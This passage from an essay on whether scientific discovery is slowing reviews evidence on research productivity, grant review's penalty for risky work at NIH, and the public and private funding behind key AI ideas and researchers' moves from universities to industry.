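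In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because rising living standards depend on percentage growth, and they maintain that this growth is getting harder to achieve. That choice is reasonable for economists, but it makes the study weaker evidence on discovery, because their figures could show a steady decline even if scientists made an equally important discovery every year.

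Progress also comes from replacing one technology with another, which studies of a single technology miss. An economist studying vacuum tubes in 1945 would have found diminishing returns and missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues tried to address this by studying medicine, where new kinds of treatment keep replacing old ones, and the whole economy. In medicine, each year of life saved took more and more clinical trials and scientific articles. For the whole economy, they used total factor productivity, which rises when output grows by more than extra workers and equipment can explain. Guzey and colleagues note that this measure has been flat in Italy since 1970, although income per person has doubled, and that it would be odd to conclude that Italian technology hasn't advanced in half a century.

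In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) object to measuring research productivity by dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers, because research can take decades to pay off and its results can lose their value later. The long delays in NIH research make this a serious objection, but a delay alone doesn't create a decline in measured productivity. If research effort grows by 5 percent a year and pays off after 20 years, dividing by today's researchers understates productivity by a factor of 2.65 in every year. The trend stays the same unless the growth of research effort speeds up or slows down.

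### More patents for each research dollar

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) used 45 years of patents from all US companies to test whether ideas are getting harder to find. It separated two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined: turning research into inventions and turning inventions into growth. The average number of patents for a given amount of research rose. Companies whose patenting grew faster also raised their productivity faster, and this link stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents don't explain fell.

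Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that patents per research dollar have risen 50 percent since 1977. The data vary so much that the true change could be smaller, but they don't fit the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues' results would imply. Breakthrough patents per research dollar tripled. These are patents whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, such as those for the telephone, the typewriter and frozen food. The article attributes slow growth to markets in which less productive companies keep their customers and better ones struggle to expand.

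The study is a strong objection to the idea that inventors are running out of things to invent, but it is weaker evidence about science. Patents and basic research can move in opposite directions, as they did between 1980 and 2006, when large American companies patented more while publishing fewer papers. Companies may also patent a larger share of their inventions than they used to, and the average patent's stock market value has fallen. The text-based results also conflict, since Bowen and colleagues found a steep decline in disruptive patents.

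### Why discoveries might be getting harder

If research productivity has fallen, one possible reason is that scientists made the easy discoveries first. Another is the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that scientists have to learn before they can do original research. For example, researchers who work until 65 and start original research at 33 instead of 28 would lose 5 of 37 productive years, or 14 percent. They can specialize to shorten their training, but then they know less about neighboring fields and need bigger teams to solve problems that cross fields.

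The evidence for the burden of knowledge is mixed. In the 2023 study, papers tended to be more disruptive where a field had more existing knowledge, while patents tended to be less disruptive. Park and his colleagues doubted the other explanation, that the easy discoveries had run out, because fields seemed unlikely to use them up at the same pace. But references missing from the data would also have affected every field at once, so they may explain the similarity between fields.

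The size of a field may matter too. Johan Chu and James Evans found that as fields grow, newer papers displace the most cited ones less often. *Below the Surface* describes their explanation as a form of ossification, in which researchers must work through a vast amount of accumulated knowledge before reaching anything new. If this is right, more funding for an already large field could produce more papers without many more new directions, and smaller fields might make better use of the money.

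Clancy lists other possible causes unrelated to how hard nature is to understand, including companies' retreat from science, the aging of the scientific workforce and the importance citations now have for scientists' careers. The distinction matters for policy because better institutions could reverse the effects of bad ones but could not bring back easy discoveries.

### Asking scientists which discoveries mattered more

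In 2018 the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen took a more direct approach by asking scientists which of two randomly chosen Nobel-winning discoveries was more important. If science were producing ever greater discoveries, recent ones should have won more than half of their comparisons with older ones. Clancy reports no clear sign that scientists preferred more recent discoveries among those made from the 1940s onward.

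Research spending and the number of scientists grew enormously over that time, so Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing less for the money spent. The survey is better evidence for this than citations are, because scientists were asked about importance. But they may have favored older discoveries, which have had longer to prove important and which they learned about as students. The science Nobels also cover only physics, chemistry and medicine, and each field gets at most one prize a year. If the number of first-rate discoveries had doubled, most of the extra ones would not have won a prize, and the survey would have missed them.

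The wait between a discovery and its prize is just as hard to interpret. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of awards went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, and the figure is now closer to 50 percent. The longer waits could mean that recent work impresses the committees less, or that there are more great discoveries than before. If a field makes two discoveries a year that deserve a prize but can receive only one, 30 discoveries will be waiting after 30 years.

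Peter Cauwels and Didier Sornette used reference books to count outstanding scientists in physics and the life sciences since 1750. The number relative to population rose until about 1950 and has fallen since, but recent work takes time to enter reference books, and teams now make many discoveries that one person might once have made. To estimate how many different ideas scientists were working on, Staša Milojević took the same number of phrases from paper titles each year and counted how many were distinct. That count grew for most of the twentieth century and fell from 2005 to 2020, apparently its longest decline since 1900. This is one of the more worrying results, because it doesn't depend on citations or on the number of papers published.

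By most of these measures, a typical paper, or a given amount of research effort, now contributes less than it once did. The measures don't show that the world makes fewer fundamental discoveries each year.

### Declines that began while funding was growing

Cuts in public funding can't have started these declines. CD scores fell fastest in the first decades after 1945, when federal spending on basic research was growing so quickly that business's share of the total shrank. The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured starts in the 1930s, before the US government paid for much research. The fall in distinct phrases comes closest to matching a funding squeeze, since federally funded research at American universities stayed below its 2011 level until 2020. But the fall began six years before that squeeze, and the data cover papers from the whole world, including China,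 where research spending was rising fast.

Weak funding could still have made matters worse. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, described earlier, 30 years of declining public support account for about half of the fall in American research productivity. Even if that is right, something else caused the other half.

Discovery seemed to slow while governments were spending more, but that doesn't show that public money makes no difference, because discovery might have slowed much more without it. The evidence on its effect comes from studies comparing researchers and fields that gained or lost funding, which found that those that lost it published less.

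Long-run trends would also be a poor way to detect the effect of a cut in research effort. If research productivity falls by 5 percent a year, a single 10 percent cut reduces output by about as much as two years of that decline. Discoveries would still be lost, but nobody could detect the loss in data this disputed.

If ideas are getting harder to find at that rate, discovery will slow even if funding stays level. Research effort would have to grow by about 5 percent a year to keep the pace steady, but federal spending on basic research grew by only a little over 1 percent a year after inflation between 2000 and 2024. The 5 percent figure comes from data on economic growth and all types of R&D, so it may not apply to basic research. Falling productivity also makes funding cuts less damaging, since a cut of a given size prevents half as many discoveries when productivity has halved.

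## Whether publication pressure and grant review discourage risky research

Individual researchers may be contributing less because they choose safer problems, and many blame their funders. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) cites a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a private program started during the covid-19 pandemic. Of these scientists, 78 percent said they would change their research significantly if they didn't have to satisfy funding agencies, for example by testing ideas that others expect to fail. People don't always do what they say they would in surveys, but the way grants work does create the pressure these scientists describe.

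### Why a sensible scientist plays safe

Suppose a safe project has a 90 percent chance of producing publishable results before its grant runs out. A bold one has a 30 percent chance, but success would be worth ten times as much to science. On average, the bold project is worth more than three times as much. An agency that funds 100 bold projects can expect about 30 to succeed, but a scientist whose only grant funds a bold project has a 70 percent chance of ending up with nothing to publish and may lose the laboratory. Arrow described the same problem for a firm with one large project.

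NIH's standard grant usually lasts three to five years. Continuing an old line of work is easier than starting a new one. In 2015 NIH funded 34.5 percent of applications to renew standard grants and 16.1 percent of applications for new ones. Paula Stephan and Chiara Franzoni, writing for Brookings (2023), say that even NIH's small exploratory grants create pressure to publish. Researchers use these grants to prepare for a standard grant, so they need results quickly.

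Agencies also tend to rank proposals by the average of the reviewers' scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that this works against novel ideas, because reviewers seldom all rate them highly. On NIH's scale, 1 is the best score and 9 the worst. Suppose three reviewers give a safe proposal 2, 2 and 2, and a bold one 1, 1 and 5, for averages of 2.0 and 2.3. An agency that can afford to fund every proposal with an average up to 2.5 funds both. If it can only afford those up to 2.1, it funds only the safe proposal, although two of the three reviewers preferred the bold one. Those two can't offset the third reviewer's 5, because they have already given the best possible score.

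Reviewers who favor a proposal may also have fewer chances to persuade skeptical colleagues. Alison O'Neil, a neuroscientist at Wesleyan University, told The Wesleyan Argus that NIH panels used to discuss the top half of proposals but now discuss only the top 30 percent.

Low success rates also increase the time researchers spend applying for each grant they win. If each proposal takes a month to write, researchers at NIH's recent success rate of 13 percent spend nearly eight months on proposals for every grant. Someone who has spent that long getting a grant has good reason not to use it for risky research.

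### Katalin Karikó's career

Karikó's career fits this account. The University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995, while funders were turning down her proposals on messenger RNA. Ten years later, she and the immunologist Drew Weissman reported a way to alter the molecule so that it didn't set off a harmful immune reaction. The discovery was essential to the leading covid-19 vaccines and won them a Nobel Prize in 2023.

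Reviewers had reason to doubt Karikó's work until someone solved the problem of the immune reaction, and nobody knows how many of the equally risky proposals they rejected would have led nowhere. But her case could understate how often reviewers miss a breakthrough. Stuart Buck of the Good Science Project told Hindustan Times that many people in her position would have left science.

### Howard Hughes researchers and prize winners

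*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) is the source of Kratsios's comparison of Howard Hughes Medical Institute researchers with federally funded ones. It follows 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, most of them initially for five years. Unlike NIH, the institute lets its researchers drop a failing project and try something else. NIH's panels also often require preliminary results, so applicants may have to do part of the research before it is funded.

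The institute's first review was lenient. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments, and a scientist's output made little difference to the decision. The second review ended 28 percent of the remaining appointments, and output did affect that decision.

The economists compared the Hughes researchers with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended largely on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prize winners with records similar to the Hughes researchers', dropped 49 scientists who had no good match, and measured how output changed in each group. A Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39 percent, papers among the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and papers among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments, when many NIH grants would already have come up for renewal.

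The Hughes researchers also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. Azoulay and his colleagues take this as a sign of greater risk-taking, but scientists who publish 39 percent more papers should have about that many more flops anyway. The two figures come from different statistical methods, but a rough comparison suggests that a typical Hughes paper was no more likely to flop and about 40 percent more likely to reach the top 1 percent. The researchers' choice of topics is better evidence of exploration, since their keywords after appointment overlapped with their earlier ones about 10 percent less than the prize winners' did.

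Selection could explain some of the difference. The institute's judges may be good at spotting scientists who are about to try something new, and no statistical adjustment can fully allow for that. At least scientists didn't select themselves, because universities had to nominate them. The institute's larger budgets are a bigger problem for the comparison. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that Hughes researchers published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists.

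NIH panels gave worse scores to the Hughes researchers' grant proposals than to the prize winners'. The Hughes researchers may have put less work into these proposals because they already had money, but the result is still odd given that they had the better record.

### Which NIH grants get renewed

Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether NIH was less likely to renew riskier grants, using 103,164 standard grants it had funded from 1980 to 2015. NIH renewed 45 percent of them when they ended. No single number captures risk, so they measured it in four ways from the papers each grant had produced. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

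| What counted as risky | Gap in renewal rate |
|---|---|
| A wide spread between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points |
| A paper with a high CD score | 11.1 points |
| Topics new to the researcher | 6.9 points |
| Topics that other NIH grantees in the field were not studying | 4.0 points |

The riskier grants did worse on all four measures, which have different flaws. NIH even penalized researchers for changing topics when the proposal it had approved said they would. The penalty was generally larger for scientists on their first standard grant and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences.

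The results are correlations, and the controls for age, field, institution and past record can't rule out other differences between researchers who take risks and those who don't. Some of the grants ended because nobody applied to renew them. The measures of risk are also based on how the earlier work turned out, and using them this way means assuming that scientists who took risks under the first grant proposed similar risks for the next. The data exclude every proposal that NIH rejected at the start, so they probably understate its caution. In another paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay proposed that NIH use its own records to check this and run randomized trials of different ways to review proposals.

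Some penalty for risk may be sensible, since scientists can be too optimistic about their own ideas. But if reviewers hold risky grants to a higher standard than safe ones, the risky grants they renew should turn out better. Patents cited papers from renewed risky grants more often than papers from renewed safe ones on all four measures, although one result reversed when the analysis controlled for the researchers' earlier productivity. This suggests that the penalty is too large, at least if patents are a reasonable guide to value.

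By contrast, grants whose papers combined medical keywords in new ways were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as risky grants were less likely to be. A new combination can still be fairly safe, so reviewers may welcome novelty as long as the project looks likely to work. But *Below the Surface* describes a field experiment in which evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower scores.

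### What bold papers earn their authors

Scientists may avoid bold projects because of how colleagues will cite the results. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry to build a network that links two chemicals once a paper mentions both. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of the links in new papers repeated existing ones, 12.4 percent joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 percent involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, although the number of untried combinations grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links.

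Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average. Those with a new link received 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. Nobody knows how often each kind of project failed, because failed projects usually leave no paper. Foster and his colleagues instead calculated how often the bolder projects would have to succeed to earn as many citations on average as the safe ones. For a new link, the chance of success relative to a safe project has to be at least

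8.38 / 11.00 = 0.76

If 90 percent of safe projects lead to a paper, about 58 percent of projects on a new chemical must do so to match their expected reward, and 69 percent of projects using the other bolder strategy. Foster and colleagues doubt that bolder projects succeed this often, which is plausible but unproven. The winners of 137 scientific prizes took these risks more often than other scientists, so the hope of a major discovery may lead some people to accept poor odds.

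Agencies could supply the missing failure rates, but they have little reason to. Pawel Sobkowicz, who wrote *Below the Surface*, asked funders how many of their projects had failed to deliver the promised breakthrough. They either answered "none" or said they did not give out such information.

Recognition for novel work also tends to come late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan followed more than a million papers published in 2001 for 14 years (*Bias against Novelty in Science*, 2016). They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and 11 percent were. In a summary for VoxEU, they report that the most novel papers had 40 percent higher odds of reaching the most-cited 1 percent of their field than comparable papers without new combinations, which still means only about 14 in every 1,000 rather than 10.

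In the first three years, however, the most novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited. Moderately novel ones took at least nine years to pull ahead. A scientist who publishes a novel paper in the third year of a four-year grant will probably have to apply for renewal before anyone recognizes its value. The most novel papers also appeared in journals whose articles receive 18 percent fewer citations on average, and their extra citations came from other fields. A panel of specialists could easily miss their importance.

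### Crowded fields and overloaded readers

Universities reward scientists for publishing many papers, but a large volume of papers may make new ideas harder to notice. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that overloaded readers understand new work by relating it to papers they already know, which encourages authors to build on those papers too. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the field's citations when it produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it produced 100,000.

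Chu and Evans used the CD index to estimate what share of a field's papers are highly disruptive, meaning in the top 5 percent of all papers on that index. The last column shows that share multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers a year in the field | Highly disruptive share | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field 100 times as large has about seven times as many highly disruptive papers. Larger fields therefore have more of these papers, but far fewer relative to their size. The CD index has the weaknesses described earlier, and Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes for the patterns they found.

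Even if too many papers slow a field down, a smaller research budget may not help. Chu and Evans warn that limiting the number of papers without changing what universities reward could discourage novel work in favor of safe work. A scientist who can publish only two papers a year has even more reason to choose projects that are certain to produce them.

AI makes the overload worse by making it faster to write a passable paper or proposal. In September 2025, NIH began limiting each researcher to six applications a year after some had submitted very large numbers, apparently with help from AI. The limit protects NIH's panels but not journal reviewers. Reviewers with less time for each paper are likely to rely more on the familiar names and topics that Chu and Evans describe.

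### What reviewers get right, and what tenure changes

NIH's reviewers do recognize some outstanding work. Grants with better review scores go on to produce more highly cited papers and patents, and the link is strongest for the rarest successes. A score about ten percentile points worse is associated with 22 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent and 16 percent fewer in the most-cited 5 percent. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that panels simply prefer mediocre work.

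But scores explain only about 1 percent of the differences in output among highly rated grants, and the comparison excludes proposals that NIH turned down. Reviewers could rank funded proposals fairly well and still reject too many risky proposals.

Tenure, the permanent job American universities offer successful professors after a trial period, is a test of whether job security alone makes scientists bolder. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 faculty members in 15 disciplines. Their output usually rose steeply until about the year before tenure. Afterwards it stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry but fell in fields such as mathematics and economics. About two thirds of the researchers took up at least one new topic within five years of getting tenure, and their work became more novel.

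After tenure, researchers also published fewer papers that ranked among the most-cited 5 percent of their field. Novel papers take longer to collect citations, so some of the decline may be temporary. The rest may come from risky projects that failed or from reduced effort, and Tripodi and colleagues can't fully separate the two. The Hughes researchers, who had both long-term support and plenty of money, produced more highly cited papers. Tenured biologists keep their jobs but still need grants to run a laboratory, so tenure removes only part of the pressure to avoid risky research.

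### What tighter budgets do to selection

Most of this evidence supports Kratsios's complaint that review panels favor the proposals their members disagree about least. NIH's special programs for risky research are too small to change this much. They made 106 awards in 2021, equal to 1.4 percent of the number of standard grants.

Longer grants would help the scientists who get them but make grants harder for others to win. The agency in the earlier example has 2,500 grants running at a time. If its grants last seven years instead of five, it spends the same amount but can start only 357 new ones each year, down from 500. More applicants would then compete for each new grant, and average scores favor safe proposals under those conditions. With a larger budget, an agency could lengthen its grants without turning more people away.

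A funding cut also reduces the number of new grants without giving anyone more time. It is less certain that scarcity has made NIH more cautious. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risk stayed roughly stable between 1980 and 2015, although competition increased. But the same penalty matters more when NIH renews fewer grants. A 9.5-percentage-point gap in renewal rates is about 21 percent of the average rate for the whole period and about 26 percent of the 2015 rate of 35.9 percent. The renewal data also exclude risky ideas that scientists decided not to propose.

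If cuts fall hardest on risky projects, breakthroughs could decline more than papers. The value of the canceled projects relative to the average, q in the formula for a 20 percent cut, would then be higher than the 0.9 estimated from review scores. Publication counts would not show the additional loss of breakthroughs, because the safe projects that survive are the most certain to produce papers.

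## Who paid for the ideas behind modern AI, and who would pay for the next

The argument about AGI adds the premises that AGI still needs a new basic approach (premise 5) and that this approach depends on public research money (premise 6). Premise 6 fits the ideas behind today's AI fairly well up to about 2015, but much less well since.

### Eight ideas and their funders

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken during training. The table lists eight ideas that made them work, dated by the best-known early paper on each. Most of the university papers name their funders.

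| Idea | What it does | Year | Where | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Works out how much each connection contributed to an error | 1986 | UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon | US Navy, a private foundation |
| Convolutional networks | Look for the same pattern all over an image | 1989 | Bell Labs | AT&T |
| Long short-term memory | Keeps information over long sequences | 1997 | Technical University of Munich and IDSIA, Lugano | German Research Foundation (public) |
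| AlexNet | Showed that a big network on graphics chips could beat other ways of recognizing images | 2012 | University of Toronto | Mainly Canadian public grants |
| Attention | Lets a network pick out the input words that matter for each output word | 2014 | University of Montreal | Canadian public agencies |
| Diffusion models | Make images by learning to remove noise | 2015 | Stanford | US Navy, Khan Academy, foundations |
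| Transformer | Relies on attention almost entirely, so chips can process a whole passage at once | 2017 | Google | Google |
| Learning from human feedback | Trains a model on people's choices between pairs of its outputs | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | OpenAI's donors, Alphabet |

Public agencies at least partly funded five of the six ideas from before 2017. Companies and donors funded both ideas from 2017. OpenAI was still a nonprofit then, and DeepMind belonged to Google's parent, Alphabet.

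Public money also helped with the ideas that companies developed. Around 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an early convolutional network at the laboratories of Japan's public broadcaster, NHK. Yann LeCun led the work at Bell Labs after a year in Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto. The Transformer's attention mechanism came from the Montreal group, which had added it to an older kind of network. Learning from human feedback is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton did much of their early work on reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts with US Air Force money.

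Like MRI, these ideas were chosen after they had succeeded. The table also can't show that they needed these particular funders. Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of backpropagation in Helsinki in 1970, Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 Harvard thesis, and LeCun worked out a version in Paris in the mid-1980s. If the US Navy had refused to fund the work in 1986, somebody else would probably have made the method famous a few years later.

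Private money paid for most of the hardware. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) attribute the 2012 turning point to the combination of graphics chips, better training methods, and ImageNet, a large set of labeled images that university researchers had released in 2009. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. People who bought games had paid for the cards' development, and no research agency had planned for that.

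### Canada's small bet on neural networks

Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation, moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto in 1987, partly because he didn't want to depend on American military funding. The move came with a fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which governments and donors fund. Over the next two decades, most AI researchers lost interest in neural networks. Other methods had clearer mathematics and did as well or better on the small data sets of the time.

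In 2004 CIFAR gave Hinton a program on neural networks that brought him together with LeCun, by then at New York University, and Yoshua Bengio at Montreal. The program cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. When the organizers of the field's main conference turned down a workshop on neural networks in 2007, the group held its own nearby with CIFAR's help. Canada's science and engineering research council provided the steadier funding. Its standard grants last five years, pay for a researcher's general program instead of a fixed project, and go to more than half of applicants.

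Neural network research also continued outside Canada. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland kept working on long short-term memory, and LeCun stayed with AT&T until the early 2000s. The Canadian case is still good evidence for premise 6, because public money supported an approach that most experts had given up on, for longer than any investor would have waited.

The Canadian program is weaker evidence that total funding matters. A program this cheap could survive a deep cut if an agency wanted to keep it, and a single rich donor could have paid for it. The way Canada gave out its money seems to have mattered more. A cut that made grants much harder to win would threaten such a program even if the agency still had plenty of money.

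Canada also kept little of the direct profit. In 2013 Hinton sold a start-up from his laboratory to Google and went to work there with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who had written the AlexNet paper with him. If the Canadian government had foreseen all this, it might reasonably have asked why it should fund the research.

### Researchers move to companies

Academic laboratories working alone built about 65 percent of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s and less than 10 percent in the 2020s, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The article also cites Stanford's AI Index on where new AI PhDs go. In 2011, about 41 percent went to companies and 42 percent stayed in academia. In 2022, 71 percent went to companies and 20 percent stayed in academia.

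A count of large models mostly measures who can afford computers, and companies often build their models on ideas from universities. The US Navy and NSF supported the work at Berkeley that made diffusion models practical in 2020, and Google lent the chips. The movement of researchers is a better sign than the number of models of where the next idea might come from.

Akcigit and colleagues measured that movement by matching the publications of 42,000 American AI researchers with census records of their jobs and pay. The share working in industry, defined as any employer other than a university or college, including hospitals, rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Between 2001 and 2021, the earnings of the best-paid 1 percent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in constant 2015 dollars. After the Transformer appeared,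 researchers under 40 left more often than before for large, long-established companies, but not for smaller or younger ones.

People who moved to industry published about 65 percent fewer papers a year than similar researchers who changed universities. They also took out 530 percent more patents, but from a low base, because few academics patent anything. Their chance of patenting in a given year rose by 6 percentage points.

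These moves explain why industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 points while its share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 percent. Based on these shares, the average university researcher published about 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher around 2001, and about 4.5 times as many in 2019. The employment data end before ChatGPT, so the shift has probably gone further.

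Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of joining a top company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, so companies hire people soon after they show promise in public. The economists estimate that these moves keep about 1,000 AI papers a year out of the public record, along with another 2,000 in other parts of computer science. The loss outside AI is more worrying because AI may need ideas from outside its current specialty.

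High pay and better computers caused most of this shift, which was well under way before the cuts of 2025, but the cuts may add to it. In *Before the Exodus?*, a survey of young scientists in all fields, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) found that barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. This is plainly bad for most sciences, but its effect on AGI is ambiguous, because a machine-learning student who gives up on universities may well join a company that is trying to build it. A funding cut could therefore bring AGI closer while making the research less open.

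Many of these researchers also grew up outside the United States. Between 2011 and 2021, 45 percent of the AI researchers in American industry were US-born, while 19 percent came from China and 10 percent from India. Other governments paid for much of their early education, and cuts to American research funding don't affect that spending.

### What AI companies still publish

Google published the Transformer in full, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. This spillover was unusually expensive for Google because it led to ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and became the most serious threat to Google's search business in years.

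Companies have since become more guarded about publishing research. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products, according to the Washington Post. A month later OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

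Research that companies keep secret still gets out, because people change jobs and a company that is behind has reasons to publish, such as attracting staff and users. In September 2024, OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before it answered, but said little about how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, published a method for training a comparable model that relied on rewarding correct answers. If this is typical, a company's secrecy delays its rivals by months.

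Secrecy hardly matters for the arrival of AGI, because a single company with the right idea would be enough. It matters more for the rest of science, because a university group can't test, correct or extend a method it has never seen. Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar also point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that company researchers use models months ahead of those available to the public.

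### The AlphaFold team

Many people regard AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as the best fundamental science an AI company has done. DeepMind started the project and released more than 200 million predictions for free. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but the team no longer existed by the summer of 2026.

The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* reports, citing the Financial Times, that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects and that nearly a quarter had left. John Jumper, one of the two Nobel winners, went to Anthropic in June, and two other central members of the team followed him. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at DeepMind, said the laboratory had concentrated on "grand challenges" for nine years and that "the strategy has evolved." DeepMind now builds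 general systems based on its Gemini models and meant to help with many kinds of research. In 爱范儿's account of the same reply, Kohli said the science team had widened its work without changing direction and still studied proteins, genomes and enzymes.

Outside scientists mostly defended DeepMind's decision to break up the AlphaFold team. John Moult, who co-founded the blind test that AlphaFold won in 2020, said in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* that DeepMind had picked a problem where success could be clearly shown, and had succeeded. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group did some of the groundwork, said she would have done the same. In 2024, DeepMind had also released enough of the latest version for other groups to build their own. A spokesperson said that many of the moves were more than a year old.

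They are probably right about AlphaFold itself. But Moult also listed problems that remain open, such as how proteins switch between shapes as they work, and these have no clear point at which they are solved. A company that prefers problems with a clear win will tend to leave such work to public laboratories. Money also seems to have mattered. According to Scientific American, the decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

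Google's long-serving scientific leaders were changing jobs at the same time. Demis Hassabis, the other Nobel winner, stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Dean left after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Alphabet among its first investors, according to Fortune (2026). He said the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) interprets this as more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries. If that is right, one of Google's most senior researchers felt too constrained even at one of the richest companies in the world, though founders usually make similar claims.

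### Whether AI is using up its ideas

A field can have plenty of money and still run short of ideas if everyone works on the same thing. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that this is happening in AI. They examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract. For each year, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all uses.

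The coefficient barely moved for 27 years, even through the rise of the web and AlexNet, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. Keyword use has narrowed, but popular keywords do not dominate it. For example, if a tenth of keywords were popular and the rest unpopular, with equal use within each group, the popular tenth would account for 36 percent of all uses at a coefficient of 0.26 and 43 percent at 0.33.

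Researchers moved into AI too. Lu and colleagues assigned each author, each year, to AI, systems or theory, depending on where most of the author's papers fell. Of 918,862 changes from one to another, 54 percent ended in AI. That is more than chance would produce, even though AI made up 40 percent of all papers in 2017 and over 55 percent in 2025. Every move out of AI ends somewhere else, so if equal numbers moved in and out, AI could be the destination of at most half of all changes. At 54 percent, at least 70,000 more moves went into AI than out. Some of these moves are small, since a single paper can change the category of someone who writes three a year. The figure also covers all 36 years, so it doesn't show by itself that the shift toward AI grew stronger after 2017.

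The claim that ideas are running out rests on a different measure, which counts each noun in the abstracts as an idea. A noun enters the count when at least ten papers a year have used it for two years in a row, and leaves when it has been below that level for three. By this count, each breakthrough set off a burst of new ideas, and the number in use rose to a new high before falling. The drop was slight after AlexNet and steep after the Transformer.

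Nouns are a poor stand-in for ideas. "Attention" and "diffusion" were ordinary words in computer science long before 2014, so two of the eight ideas in the table would not have registered as new, while the name of a commercial chatbot would. The researchers got similar results with phrases in place of single nouns, which helps with the problem of old words but not much with the problem of product names. They also say that too few years have passed since 2022 for a firm conclusion about language models. Chatbots now help write many abstracts, which could make the vocabulary more uniform whatever the research is about.

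In contrast, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) found little decline in how much the average paper at one large AI conference changed the direction of research. It scored papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 on how far the work that followed them departed from the work they built on. The average score was 0.82 in 2017 and 0.75 in its lowest year, while submissions grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. If the average paper remained nearly as likely to change the direction of research, then with 24 times as many papers, AI produced far more such changes in 2025 than in 2017. However, the study only counts citations within that conference, and recent papers have had little time to influence others.

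These results make it likely that attention in computer science has narrowed, but they don't show whether the field has missed important ideas as a result. Public agencies could counter the narrowing by funding research that companies ignore, as Canada did. American policy currently does the reverse, since the White House's 2027 budget request would protect NSF's AI research while deeply cutting its computer science budget.

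### Money for other approaches

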